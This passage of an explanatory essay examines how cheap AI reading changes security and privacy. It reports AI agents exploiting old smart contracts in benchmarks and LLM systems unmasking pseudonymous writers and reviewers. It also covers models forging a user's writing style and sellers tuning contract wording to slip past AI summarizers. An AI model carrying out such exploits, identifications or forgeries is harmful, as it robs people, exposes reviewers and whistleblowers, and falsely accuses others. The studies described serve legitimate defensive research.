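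This is hard to reconcile with the 56% on SCONE-bench, which also covers thefts that happened after the models were trained. But the setups were quite different. SCONE-bench's agents started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, and a contract counted as robbed if any of eight attempts worked. Peng and colleagues made their agents gather the necessary tokens themselves. I expect a real thief's setup to be more like SCONE-bench's, since a thief has no reason to make the theft harder.

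*CyberChainBench*, from June 2026, used newer models and gave them more help, telling each agent which function was faulty and what kind of flaw it had. GPT-5.5 took on average 43.7% of what the original thief had taken, for $2.39 per contract. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro took 36.6% for $0.37, so a thief could spend over 80% less and lose about a sixth of the takings. Repair was harder. Where a fix was possible, GPT-5.5 blocked the theft without breaking normal use in 23.4% of cases, close to the 26% rate of clean patches in 1Password's test on ordinary software.

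### Thefts from old contracts

If thieves are already taking advantage of how little effort it now takes to read code, thefts from contracts that have sat untouched for years should become more common and smaller. According to Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026), the security firm CertiK counted 73 thefts that exploited code at least a year old in the first half of 2026, against 45 in the whole of 2025, which is more than three times the 2025 rate. *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026), from the security firm Beosin, describes 33 thefts from outdated contracts on BNB Chain (formerly Binance Smart Chain), with losses from $10,000 to hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Beosin blames AI tools that scan old contracts in bulk.

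In January 2026, somebody took $26.44 million from Truebit, a company that handles heavy computations for blockchain projects, The Record reported. The faulty code was more than five years old. The thief seems to have robbed a smaller target first, using the same address twelve days earlier to take 5 ether, about $15,000, from a project called Sparkle, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, concluded that the thief was searching methodically through many contracts. Several researchers told DL News that AI could have found the Truebit flaw, but nobody has shown that it did.

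It is rarely possible to show how a thief found a flaw, because the transaction looks the same whatever the method. The number of contracts more than a year old also grows every year, so some increase would have happened anyway, though I doubt that this explains a tripling.

Skeptics say the danger is exaggerated. Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly called it a "false alarm" and noted that the median theft is getting smaller. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) cites figures from Immunefi, which runs bug bounties, showing that losses from exploits in decentralized finance (financial services run by smart contracts) were 74% below their 2022 peak. But Immunefi also counted more incidents than in any previous half-year, and the model predicts many small thefts when *c* falls. The skeptics are right about total losses. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) attributes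 $151.6 million of the $1.32 billion lost in the first half of the year to flaws in code. Stolen wallets and phishing cost far more, and neither depends much on anyone reading a contract.

Contracts that are difficult to read are losing protection too. Chainalysis traced $36.7 million in thefts from contracts whose owners had never published readable source code. The auditing firm zkSecurity says projects that use advanced cryptography, such as *zero-knowledge proofs*, had an "accidental shelter" because few attackers understood the cryptography and the projects often held less money than simpler contracts. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. In 2026, the firm saw the first two known exploits against live systems that use these proofs. In one, friendly hackers rescued about $1.5 million before attackers could take it.

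Huang, Ji and colleagues propose making contracts laborious to read again. Their system, DeLLMGuard, leaves the source code public but splits the running program across several blockchain addresses, so an agent has to work out how the pieces fit together before it can look for a flaw. Project owners can give their own auditors a map of the pieces. In tests on 387 flawed contracts, the share of flaws that three AI agents identified correctly fell from 23.5% to 6.6%, and much of the protection remained when the agents knew how the system worked.

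If finds in a real scan fell by the same proportion, the break-even in the SCONE-bench scan would rise from $1,738 to about $6,200. At Roodman and Bye's rate, that gain would last about six months. The flaw would also remain, and volunteers like the one who rescued the tokens would have a harder time finding it. A specialist quoted by DL News recommends the opposite approach, in which developers keep scanning their own contracts with the latest models, because "'Audited once' is no longer a serious security model." This can work for projects that still have developers, but many old contracts have none.

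### Why one reader in a thousand isn't enough

In ordinary consumer contracts, the seller has usually written the terms and the buyer hasn't read them. According to Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, nobody seriously disputes that most people skip the small print, yet everyone assumes that courts will enforce it. The best measurement comes from *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014), which tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Opening the license took very little effort, so the researchers concluded that the obstacle was reading and understanding it.

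Economists have argued that it might not matter if most buyers don't read contracts. Under the *informed-minority hypothesis*, a seller in a competitive market who offers everyone the same terms will drop a bad clause if enough careful buyers buy elsewhere because of it, which also benefits the buyers who never read the terms. People often cite this argument against regulating consumer contracts.

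How many careful buyers are enough? Suppose a seller makes *m* on each sale, and a harsh clause brings in an extra *g* from each customer who stays. If a share *f* of customers read the clause and leave because of it, the clause loses money when

*f* × *m* > (1 − *f*) × *g*

With *m* = $10 and *g* = $0.50 (invented figures), *f* has to be above 4.8% for the clause to lose the seller money. If two customers in a thousand opened the license and both left, a seller with 10,000 potential customers would lose $200 in sales and gain $4,990 from the rest. At that rate, any clause worth more than about two cents per customer would be profitable. The true share who leave is probably even smaller, because not everyone who opens a license reads it, finds the bad clause and gives up the purchase.

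### AI readers

In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, Arbel and Becher (2022) argue that language models could change this. A *smart reader*, their term for a tool that reads and assesses contracts, could explain a contract in simple language, pick out what matters to a particular buyer and compare the terms with those of other sellers. Arbel (2022) calls the present situation, in which consumers ignore terms that are too complicated for them, a "dismal equilibrium" that such tools could disrupt. Smart readers would raise *f* in the formula above. If a browser checked every license automatically and warned about the few bad ones, a shopper wouldn't need to ask for summaries.

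This works only if the tools are accurate. Arbel and Becher tested language models on consumer contracts and privacy policies, and Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses* reproduces their summary. The models shortened the contracts by 49% and turned college-level language into something a fifth-grader could read, without losing too much essential information. But they sometimes got legal terms wrong or gave a misleading account of a contract. Arbel and Becher thought the tools were good enough for everyday purchases, where nobody would hire a lawyer, but not a replacement for lawyers.

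Newer models probably make fewer mistakes when summarizing contracts, but these mistakes are harder to catch than those of an agent that reads smart contracts. The agent can simulate its theft and see whether the money moves. A shopper who gets a wrong summary of a refund clause will find out only when the seller refuses a refund, if at all. Halving a contract's length also doesn't help much on its own. A 10,000-word contract cut to 5,100 words still takes about 20 minutes to read, and nearly everyone in the study by Bakos and colleagues spent no time on the license at all. A short warning would be more useful, though it would leave out more.

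Sellers can use AI too, and a company could run each draft of its terms through the popular AI readers, rewording a harsh clause until their summaries no longer mention it. It would have to do this only once for all its customers, so the cost per customer would be tiny. This tactic has limits, because courts often interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it, and a consumer group could run several models over the same contract and publish the results. Still, a tool that works well on today's contracts may do worse once sellers start writing with it in mind.

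A more basic objection is that understanding a contract doesn't give the buyer an alternative. If every airline or phone company uses the same clause, a buyer who learns about it can only accept it or do without the service. In the model of scrutiny, *v* is then close to zero, and reading isn't worthwhile even when it is free. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) found that displaying a software license more prominently hardly increased the number of readers, and that those who read it were just as likely to buy whatever kind of license it was. Perhaps they had no better option, understood the terms and didn't mind them, or didn't understand what they read. An AI reader could help in the last case.

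All this assumes that sellers include harsh terms on purpose. The law professor Hoffman suggests in *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant* that some of the mess in consumer contracts comes from "mindless copying". If so, some sellers haven't read their contracts carefully either, and a company might drop a clause it never needed once somebody pointed it out. If reading contracts took less effort, some of them could then improve without a single customer leaving.

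AI tools that read contracts could also leave some buyers worse off in court. Arbel and Becher warn that judges and policymakers might become less vigilant too early, because better tools make it easier to believe that buyers understand what they agree to. A judge who now strikes out an outrageous clause partly because no ordinary person would have found it might decide that anyone could have found it by asking an AI model. Buyers who hadn't asked would lose that protection, even if market pressure hadn't improved their terms.

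## Does a pseudonym still hide its owner?

*Deanonymization* means working out who is behind an anonymous or pseudonymous text, account or record. Computer scientists have known for decades that it is often possible, but most pseudonyms still hid their owners because the work took too long. People do read pseudonymous posts, unlike most code and most contracts, but hardly anyone reads all of a stranger's posts, notes every detail about a job, a town or a dog, and then looks for the one person who fits.

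### Why pseudonyms held

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) traces the problem back to the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who showed that ZIP code, date of birth and sex single out 87% of Americans. About 40,000 ZIP codes, 30,000 birth dates and two sexes give 2.4 billion combinations for a population that was then under 300 million, so most people have a combination to themselves. Matching such facts against the public voter list, which also gave names, identified people in Massachusetts hospital records.

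In 2006 Netflix published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, with random numbers in place of names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that an attacker who knows between two and eight of a subscriber's ratings can usually find the whole record, even if the dates are two weeks off and a few ratings are wrong. Their method scores each record by how well it fits what the attacker knows, gives rarely watched films more weight, and accepts the best record only if it scores well above the next one. For the vast majority of subscribers, nobody else in the data had a similar record. Narayanan and Shmatikov used reviews on the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known people, and could infer those people's apparent politics.

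Schneier (2007), in *Anonymity and the Netflix Dataset*, stressed that the researchers had not reversed the anonymity of the entire dataset. An attacker needed some outside knowledge about each target, and both sets of data had to be tables with columns for films, ratings and dates. Forum posts have no such columns, so somebody had to read them and write down the facts before they could be matched in this way. Lermen and colleagues say that investigators reserved this effort for valuable targets, such as the people behind Silk Road, an online drug market.

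*Practical obscurity* is the privacy of information that is open to anyone but too laborious to find or combine. In the model used so far, *c* for a typical forum account was several hours of skilled work, and *v* was close to nothing for anyone but an enemy. The information needed to identify the account's owner was usually public. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) note in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a look back at their own work, that 33 bits are enough to single out one person in the world, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. A fact true of one person in a thousand supplies about 10 bits, so four such facts are enough if they are unrelated. Most people who have posted for a few years have revealed far more than that.

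### An agent with a search engine

Language models can read the posts and write down the facts. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, first had AI agents repeat the Netflix attack with only general instructions in plain English. Given two slightly wrong ratings and 1,000 records to choose from, GPT-5 picked the right record 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53.3% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method. GPT-5's improvement is modest, and it matters less than the fact that nobody had to design a matching formula.

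The same researchers then tested the agent on free text, using search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 under numbers instead of names. They picked 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests. For 10 of them, the agent found a name that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. They chose promising cases, so 10 in 40 isn't a typical success rate. Naming a history's owner also links that person to any searches in it about illness, debt or divorce.

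In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews in which an AI had asked 125 scientists how they used AI. It had first removed some identifying details. In 24 of the interviews, the scientist described published work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used an AI agent to link six of these to a particular publication. Some of the publications were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some participants had criticized colleagues, doubted their own technical skills or described uses of AI that their institutions might forbid. When Li reported this, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to publication and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard."

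Nobody can be certain that Li's six matches are right, because the scientists haven't confirmed them. Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the interviews and believe that it named nine people correctly and two wrongly, but they also had to judge this by hand. For a firmer test, they needed pseudonymous accounts with known owners, so they found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model removed the names, links and other direct identifiers, and the agent got a summary of what was left.

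The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Its *recall*, the share of findable targets that it found, was 67%. Each profile cost $1 to $4, so a correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6. The researchers estimate that a person would have needed hours for each. The agent did less well on two small groups from the discussion site Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics, but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, probably because their posts seldom mentioned a particular employer or project.

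### Matching one crowd against another

Nobody can tell how much of a web-browsing agent's success comes from the search engine, so Lermen and colleagues also built a system that compares two fixed collections of profiles in four stages. In the first, *extract*, a language model lists the revealing details in each person's posts. The *search* stage turns each list into a string of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and uses them to find the closest candidates. In the *reason* stage, a stronger model compares the candidates with the target and picks one or none. The *calibrate* stage assigns a confidence level to each match. The attacker ignores matches below some threshold, and raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall.

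In the main test, the system tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, it found 45.1% of them. The Netflix method, adapted to jobs, cities and programming languages, found 0.1%. Without its reasoning stage, the system found only 4.4%, so most of the improvement comes from a model reasoning over a shortlist.

| What the system had to match | Older method, recall at 99% precision | New system, recall at 99% precision | New system, recall at 90% precision |
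|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Reddit users' earlier and later comments, a year apart | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |
| Reddit users' comments in different film forums | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |

The system did poorly on the film test because it could use only people's opinions of films, and about half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more. A larger pool of accounts protects the target only a little. When the pool of Hacker News accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55%. Extending that trend to a million accounts gives a rough guess of 45%.

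The researchers acknowledge that their samples are biased. They expect the Hacker News profiles to be easier to identify than average, because someone who links to a LinkedIn page may never have cared about anonymity and probably wrote less guardedly. The Reddit tests avoid that problem by splitting one account in two, but two halves of an account resemble each other more than a person's official account resembles a secret one. For both reasons, recall may well be lower in the real world.

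They argue, however, that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary people, since a careful attacker has no reason to guess wrongly about them more often. This is plausible, but how far to trust a name the system produces also depends on how many of the targets have an account to find.

### When most targets have no match

Every LinkedIn profile in the main test belonged to someone with a Hacker News account in the pool. Real attackers seldom know this. Narayanan and Shmatikov faced the same problem, because Netflix had published the records of less than an eighth of its subscribers, so their method also had to recognize when a target wasn't there. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

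precision = (*π* × *r*) / (*π* × *r* + *π* × *w* + (1 − *π*) × *f*)

Here *π* is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. For targets with a match, *r* is the share the system identifies correctly (the recall) and *w* is the share for which it picks the wrong person. For targets without a match, *f* is the share for which it names somebody anyway (a false alarm). Suppose an attacker runs the system on 100,000 targets, with *r* = 0.45, *w* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.001. These are illustrative values for a system that rarely names the wrong person.

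| Targets with a match | Correct names | Wrong names, match existed | Wrong names, no match existed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45,000 | 1,000 | 0 | about 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 450 | 10 | 99 | about 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45 | 1 | 100 | about 31% |

The system is equally good in all three rows. In the last row it still finds 45% of the people it could find, but more than two-thirds of the names it gives are wrong.

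Lermen and colleagues calculate that, on the split Reddit accounts, the system would keep a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. With the illustrative rates, precision would be about 4%. An attacker can increase precision by raising the threshold until false alarms almost disappear, though the system then finds fewer people. But 90% precision at that rarity allows only about one false alarm per million targets without a match, and the researchers had just 5,000 such targets to test. Their figure must come from a threshold at which none of the 5,000 set off a false alarm. That result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 6 in 10,000, at which precision would be 1.5%. The test therefore doesn't show whether the system works when matches are this rare, and the researchers offer the claim as a conjecture.

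Attackers can sometimes raise *π* by choosing their targets well. Someone who looks for a town councillor's secret account on that town's forum has a much better chance than someone who tries every councillor in the country. But a name is harder to check than an exploit, because an attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works and usually has no similar test for a name.

### One text and no search

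All these attacks need a fair amount of writing, and most also need a search engine or a pool of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (December 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave a model one text and asked who wrote it. The model had no web access and no list of names, so it could draw only on what it had learned in training.

The researchers also tested the models on 15,136 reviews written for the 2020 edition of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote each one had ever been public. Hal Daumé, a member of the team who had been a program chair of the conference, ran this test alone so that none of the others saw the reviews. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right reviewer for 55% of them. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, identified 49%, and DeepSeek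 V4.1 Flash, an *open-weight* model (one whose files anyone can download and run), identified 5%. By the researchers' incomplete estimate, all their tests on human authors cost about $2,700, or a few cents per answer.

On Reddit, Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of new comments of at least 200 words, but its accuracy varied widely. It was right 69% of the time for people with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over a year, and 2% of the time for those with none. Accuracy also varied by topic, from 79% in a forum about the programming language C++ to 13% in one about anthropology. Someone who posts a confession from a new account wants to keep it separate from their main account as well as from their legal name. Once a model has linked the two accounts, an agent like the one Lermen and colleagues built can look for the person behind the main account.

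The pattern makes sense if the model is recognizing people whose writing it saw in training. Desai and colleagues asked the models how familiar they were with each person, giving only the name or username. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none by people it rated as unknown. It also recognized every story by fiction writers with over 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of stories by those without a profile there. People who have published little are therefore still fairly safe from this method. However, for Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38% when the researchers let it reason for as long as possible.

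Anonymous writers can be identified by what they say as well as by their style. When Fable 5.2 identified a reviewer for one of the *Nature* journals, it relied on the reviewer's description of their specialty, a particular position in a debate about wellbeing and income, and British spelling with slightly foreign grammar. The subject of the paper under review is rarely enough on its own. Opus 5.5 could name the reviewer for 28% of published reviews when it saw the review, but for only 2% when it saw just the paper's title and abstract.

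### Reviewers, whistleblowers and people wrongly named

Many scientific journals and conferences use *double-blind* review, in which authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. Hiding the authors' names is meant to stop reviewers from favoring famous people and institutions. The authors' anonymity was never very secure, since an expert could often guess who they were from the references. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) finds that models given only a title and abstract can narrow down a list of five plausible experts more efficiently than humans can.

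Exposing the reviewers may do more damage. A young researcher who recommends rejecting a senior colleague's paper relies on the colleague never finding out. The colleague has the review and a strong motive, and can now try to identify its writer for a few cents. Often there is also a list of possible reviewers. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names that ICML had published as its reviewers, accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the best possible score was 84%. The reviewers of 2020 could not have planned for this, and every author who submitted a paper that year may still have the reviews.

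How easily a whistleblower can be identified depends on who is searching. Suppose a nurse who has never published anything writes an anonymous letter about unsafe practices at her hospital. A stranger who pastes the letter into a chatbot will probably not learn who wrote it, because the model wasn't trained on her writing. But the hospital has a staff list and years of her emails. If the letter clearly comes from an employee, *π* is close to 1, the most favorable case for the searcher. None of these studies tested an employer's search, but comparing a text with known writing is close to what the four-stage system already does. An employer who wants to punish somebody may also accept lower precision than a court would.

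In the model of scrutiny, a searcher who gets a wrong name loses a little time. The person wrongly named may lose much more and has no easy way to prove the mistake, since the real author would also deny writing the text. The best models rarely make confident mistakes. Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more in 0.3% of its answers, but if people asked it about a million texts, that would still be 3,000 confident false accusations. The people accused would presumably have published in the same field, because a model can't recall someone who doesn't appear in its training data.

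Weaker models are less reliable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time. When it stated a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 7% of the time, compared with 87% for Fable 5.2. An angry author who uses a cheap model and doesn't know how unreliable it is will probably blame the wrong reviewer.

Someone could also cause a false match on purpose. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, given only the username and the forum, and then asked the same model who had written them. It attributed at least one of two forgeries to the target for 45% of the 166 accounts that it called familiar and could identify from real comments. This is a good reason not to treat a model's answer as proof of authorship, though the test doesn't show that the forgeries would fool a human reader.

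### What a writer can do

The obvious defense is to have an AI model rewrite the text. Desai and colleagues tested this by telling Gemini 4 Argon to disguise the author's style but keep the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy at identifying the writer fell from 41% to about 16% for unpublished reviews that colleagues had volunteered, from 17% to 10% for Reddit comments, and only from 35% to 31% for research papers. Rewriting also did little to hide well-known writers. Of 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 called very familiar, it recognized 32 before the rewriting and 27.5 on average after it. Desai and colleagues didn't test Fable 5.2, the strongest model, on the rewritten texts. Rewriting probably helps even less against Lermen and colleagues' system, which relies mainly on what people say about themselves.

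Letting an AI model write the whole text may hide more, though it would be a poor solution for peer review. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for about 4% of the published reviews that a detector labeled as AI-written, against 39% of the others. Part of that gap may be because the model was asked for a human author, and because reviewers who use AI may be less well known.

Deleting old posts doesn't affect models that have already trained on them, and copies survive elsewhere. Lermen and colleagues, for example, took their split Reddit accounts from archives of comments that anyone can download. Deletion could still help against an agent that searches the live web, and against future models if their makers haven't kept the old data.

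Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how fast anyone can download user data, watch for automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures would slow down an attacker who needs 89,000 profiles, but an attacker with one target needs only a few pages. Desai and colleagues' method doesn't require downloading any, because the attacker already has the text.

Models could also refuse to answer, but at present they rarely do through the API, the interface that programmers use. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments through the API and for 323 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so how a developer sets up access makes a large difference. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals will stop determined attackers, because summarizing profiles and ranking search results are ordinary tasks. An open-weight model is also beyond its maker's control, although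 the one that Desai and colleagues tested was poor at naming people.

Refusals and warnings may work better for users who mean no harm. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables that had one person in common, along with harmless jobs such as finding out whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified that person in 70% to 80% of cases without being asked to. An instruction to protect privacy cut this to 7%, with little loss of usefulness. When the user asked for a particular person's record, the same instruction cut Claude's success from 98% to 3%, but its score for completing the legitimate part of the task also dropped from 0.99 to 0.45. GPT-5's success fell to 2%, while its score dropped only from 0.87 to 0.82, so the loss of usefulness depends on the model.

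People can still protect a pseudonym by revealing less. In the film test, the system found few of the people whose two sets of comments had only one film in common. Someone who really needs to hide can open a new account for each subject, post briefly and leave out details such as their job, town and dog. Most people would give up a lot by doing this, because the long record of posts that can now identify them is also what lets them make friends and build a reputation under a lasting pseudonym.

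## Are public records still obscure if a machine can search them all?

A court file or a property deed usually has a real name on it, so a searcher doesn't have to work out whom it is about. These records used to be private in practice because they were kept in thousands of separate offices, and anyone curious about a stranger had to guess which offices to try. The US Supreme Court relied on this protection, known as practical obscurity, in a 1989 decision about a criminal record.

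### The Medico rap sheet

In the 1970s, a CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the Medico brothers' criminal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal documents. A state commission had said that organized crime dominated the family's company, which had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the files of the brothers who had died but withheld the file of Charles, the only one still alive.

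A *rap sheet* lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. The FBI had compiled rap sheets on more than 24 million people from reports by police forces across the country. Most of the events listed were on the public record somewhere, but 47 states restricted access to summaries of them, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press* (1989). An appeals court had sided with the journalists in the case because the original information was public.

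The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held that FOIA's privacy exemption covers rap sheets on private citizens as a category. It saw "a vast difference" between a computerized summary in one place and records that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up. It reasoned that nobody would need FOIA to get the summaries if they were freely available.

A compilation matters because gathering the same records separately can be expensive. Suppose it costs $20 to ask one courthouse about one person. The United States has roughly 3,000 counties, so asking all of them would cost $60,000, while a request to the FBI would cost little more than a stamp. If every county put its files online and an agent could check each for two cents, the full search would cost $60. Anyone could then compile something close to a rap sheet without asking the FBI.

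The decision doesn't prevent that, because it concerns what federal agencies release, not what private searchers compile. It also did little for the press. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), guidance from the winning side, told agencies to ignore who was asking and why, and to count only the public's interest in learning how the government did its own work. The Court accepted that the public had some interest in Medico's past, but not of this kind.

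### What makes information obscure

Later courts applied the idea mainly to paper. In 2009 New Jersey's highest court ordered that Social Security numbers be redacted from property records before a company could put the records in a searchable database, even though anyone could already read the unredacted records at the clerk's office. *The Case for Online Obscurity* (Hartzog and Stutzman, 2013) shows that courts have been less willing to apply the idea to the web. One federal court found that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in a photograph on a website that was still under construction. A record that moves from a courthouse basement to the web may therefore lose legal protection just as it becomes easier to find.

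Hartzog and Stutzman call information obscure online if it lacks at least one of four things a stranger needs to find or understand it. These are *search visibility* (a search engine can find it), *unprotected access* (no password or privacy setting restricts access), *identification* (it is linked to a particular person) and *clarity* (an outsider can tell what it means). An invitation-only blog that Google doesn't index lacks the first two. A public Twitter account with a first name and a blurry photograph is easy to find, but most readers won't know whose it is or understand all the posts.

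AI probably changes clarity the most. Teenagers write posts that their friends understand but their parents don't, and old deeds are full of legal shorthand, but a language model can often interpret both because its training data includes many examples. Pseudonyms also give less protection against identification now that agents can work out who is behind them. Search visibility matters less when an agent can fill in a county's search form or read scanned pages that Google has never indexed. Access changes least, since an agent still needs the password and can't read a paper file that nobody has scanned.

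AI mostly adds the kind of searchers that Stanford CIS (2013), the website of a law school's internet center, called "less committed folks", such as an employer with a stack of applications or a neighbor with a grudge who spends an evening searching.

### Records that nobody looked up

| Record | What used to prevent mass use | What can still prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Court files | Separate courthouses, copying fees, slow reading | Sealing; files that exist only on paper |
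| Property and company registers | Lookup by address or company, not by person | Fees and limits on bulk copying |
| Old news | Microfilm and poor indexes | Paywalls; articles nobody has digitized |
| Professional licences | A separate search form for each state and profession | Limits on automated queries |
| Archived web pages | The searcher needed the page's old address | Removal from the archive |
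| Badly redacted documents | Few readers tested the black boxes | Real deletion of the text underneath |

Companies were compiling property and address records long before language models, and these collections can be dangerous. According to an FBI affidavit, the man suspected of killing the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home in June 2025 had notebooks listing 11 websites that sell or give away people's addresses. Since January 2025, the UK's company register has let more people apply to hide a home address in old filings, but this doesn't remove copies that others have already made.

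Old news reports can undo a court's effort to protect someone. *Anonymity at Risk* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) reports that, over about a decade, at least 18 people in Switzerland asked to change their names because press coverage had let others identify them as convicts.

Web pages can lose their obscurity when a search engine indexes them. In 2025, Google's results included thousands of ChatGPT conversations. Their owners had created share links and made them discoverable, in many cases probably without realizing what that meant. OpenAI withdrew the option, but the investigator Henk van Ess then found many of the conversations in the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages. Schneier (2026) notes in *Crypto-Gram* that some Claude conversations also appeared on Google a year later.

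A black box drawn over text in a digital document may leave the text in the file. In December 2025, soon after the US Justice Department released court documents about Jeffrey Epstein, readers recovered blacked-out passages by copying the text and pasting it elsewhere. This takes no skill, and the documents were famous enough for people to try it. A similar mistake in a planning dispute could go unnoticed for years, until somebody has a machine check every file in the archive for it.

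### Harmless facts in combination

A property deed lists a woman's address, a licensing board lists her workplace, and a running club posts her times for its regular Tuesday race. Each fact is harmless enough alone, but a stalker who combines them knows where she lives and works and when she is out. The agent that Ko and colleagues ran on old AOL search histories likewise needed a combination of clues, such as a job, a region and a public affiliation, to identify someone by name.

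Officials usually decide what to publish one document or register at a time, so they rarely consider such combinations. Twenty registers form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and adding one more creates another 20 pairs and 190 groups of three. No clerk could review all of these, but a searcher doesn't need to, because an agent can start with one person and follow whatever connections it finds.

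The best-known case predates AI agents by two decades. Around 2003, Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University in Virginia, used publicly available material to map the fiber-optic cables that connect American businesses. He could click on a bank in Manhattan and see which communication lines ran into it. Laura Blumenfeld reported in *The Washington Post* that the map alarmed government officials and executives. Richard Clarke, who had recently been the White House's cybersecurity adviser, suggested that Gorman get his grade and then burn the dissertation.

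Burning Gorman's work would not have removed any of the material he had used. His map was hard to reproduce because making it had taken a trained geographer years. An AI agent can now do much of the collecting. Some of the difficulty remains because old maps contradict each other and a cable may not run where its permit shows.

### Challenging voters in bulk

Many US states let one voter challenge another's right to be on the electoral roll. Legislators expected challenges to come from people who knew, for example, that a neighbor had died or moved away, and some states still require personal knowledge. Learning such things took effort, so there were few challenges. Programs such as EagleAI and IV3 now make it easier for volunteers to compare the roll with other records, including changes of address, and to prepare challenges in bulk.

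Before Georgia's Senate runoffs in January 2021, the activist group True the Vote announced challenges to 364,000 voters. Most counties rejected the challenges. Later that year, the state passed a law saying that one person could challenge any number of voters. ProPublica counted nearly 100,000 challenges over the next two years, and six people filed about 89,000 of them. Roughly 11,000 challenges succeeded, and officials either removed the voter or marked the registration as challenged.

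Matching records by name and date of birth produces more errors than one might expect. If 1,000 voters in a large state share a common name, they form 499,500 pairs. The chance that two adults were born on the same day of the same year is very roughly 1 in 22,000, so about 23 pairs will match by coincidence. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) studied a program that compared voter rolls across states to find people registered twice. The paper estimated that one of the program's proposed methods for removing duplicates would impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented.

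Change-of-address data are more reliable but still wrong about many people, partly because students and soldiers may redirect their mail without giving up their homes. In Wisconsin, Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021) found that at least 4% of registered voters whom officials suspected of having moved later voted at the address where they were registered. Minority voters were twice as likely as white voters to be wrongly listed. The true error rate is probably higher, because the method misses people who hadn't moved but didn't vote.

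The county has to check each challenge. Gwinnett County, near Atlanta, received about 37,000 challenges in 2022. At an assumed ten minutes each, that is more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of work for one person, and the checks have to be finished before the election. Officials have mostly responded by rejecting large batches that contain no evidence about the individual voters. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that True the Vote had not illegally intimidated voters, but wrote that its list "utterly lacked reliability". The same year, Georgia changed its law so that a change-of-address record alone is not enough to sustain a challenge.

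Federal law gives voters some protection, whatever a database contains and however easily its records can be matched. States may not run systematic removal programs in the 90 days before a federal election. Before they remove someone for moving, they generally need either the voter's written confirmation or an unanswered notice followed by a wait of two federal elections.

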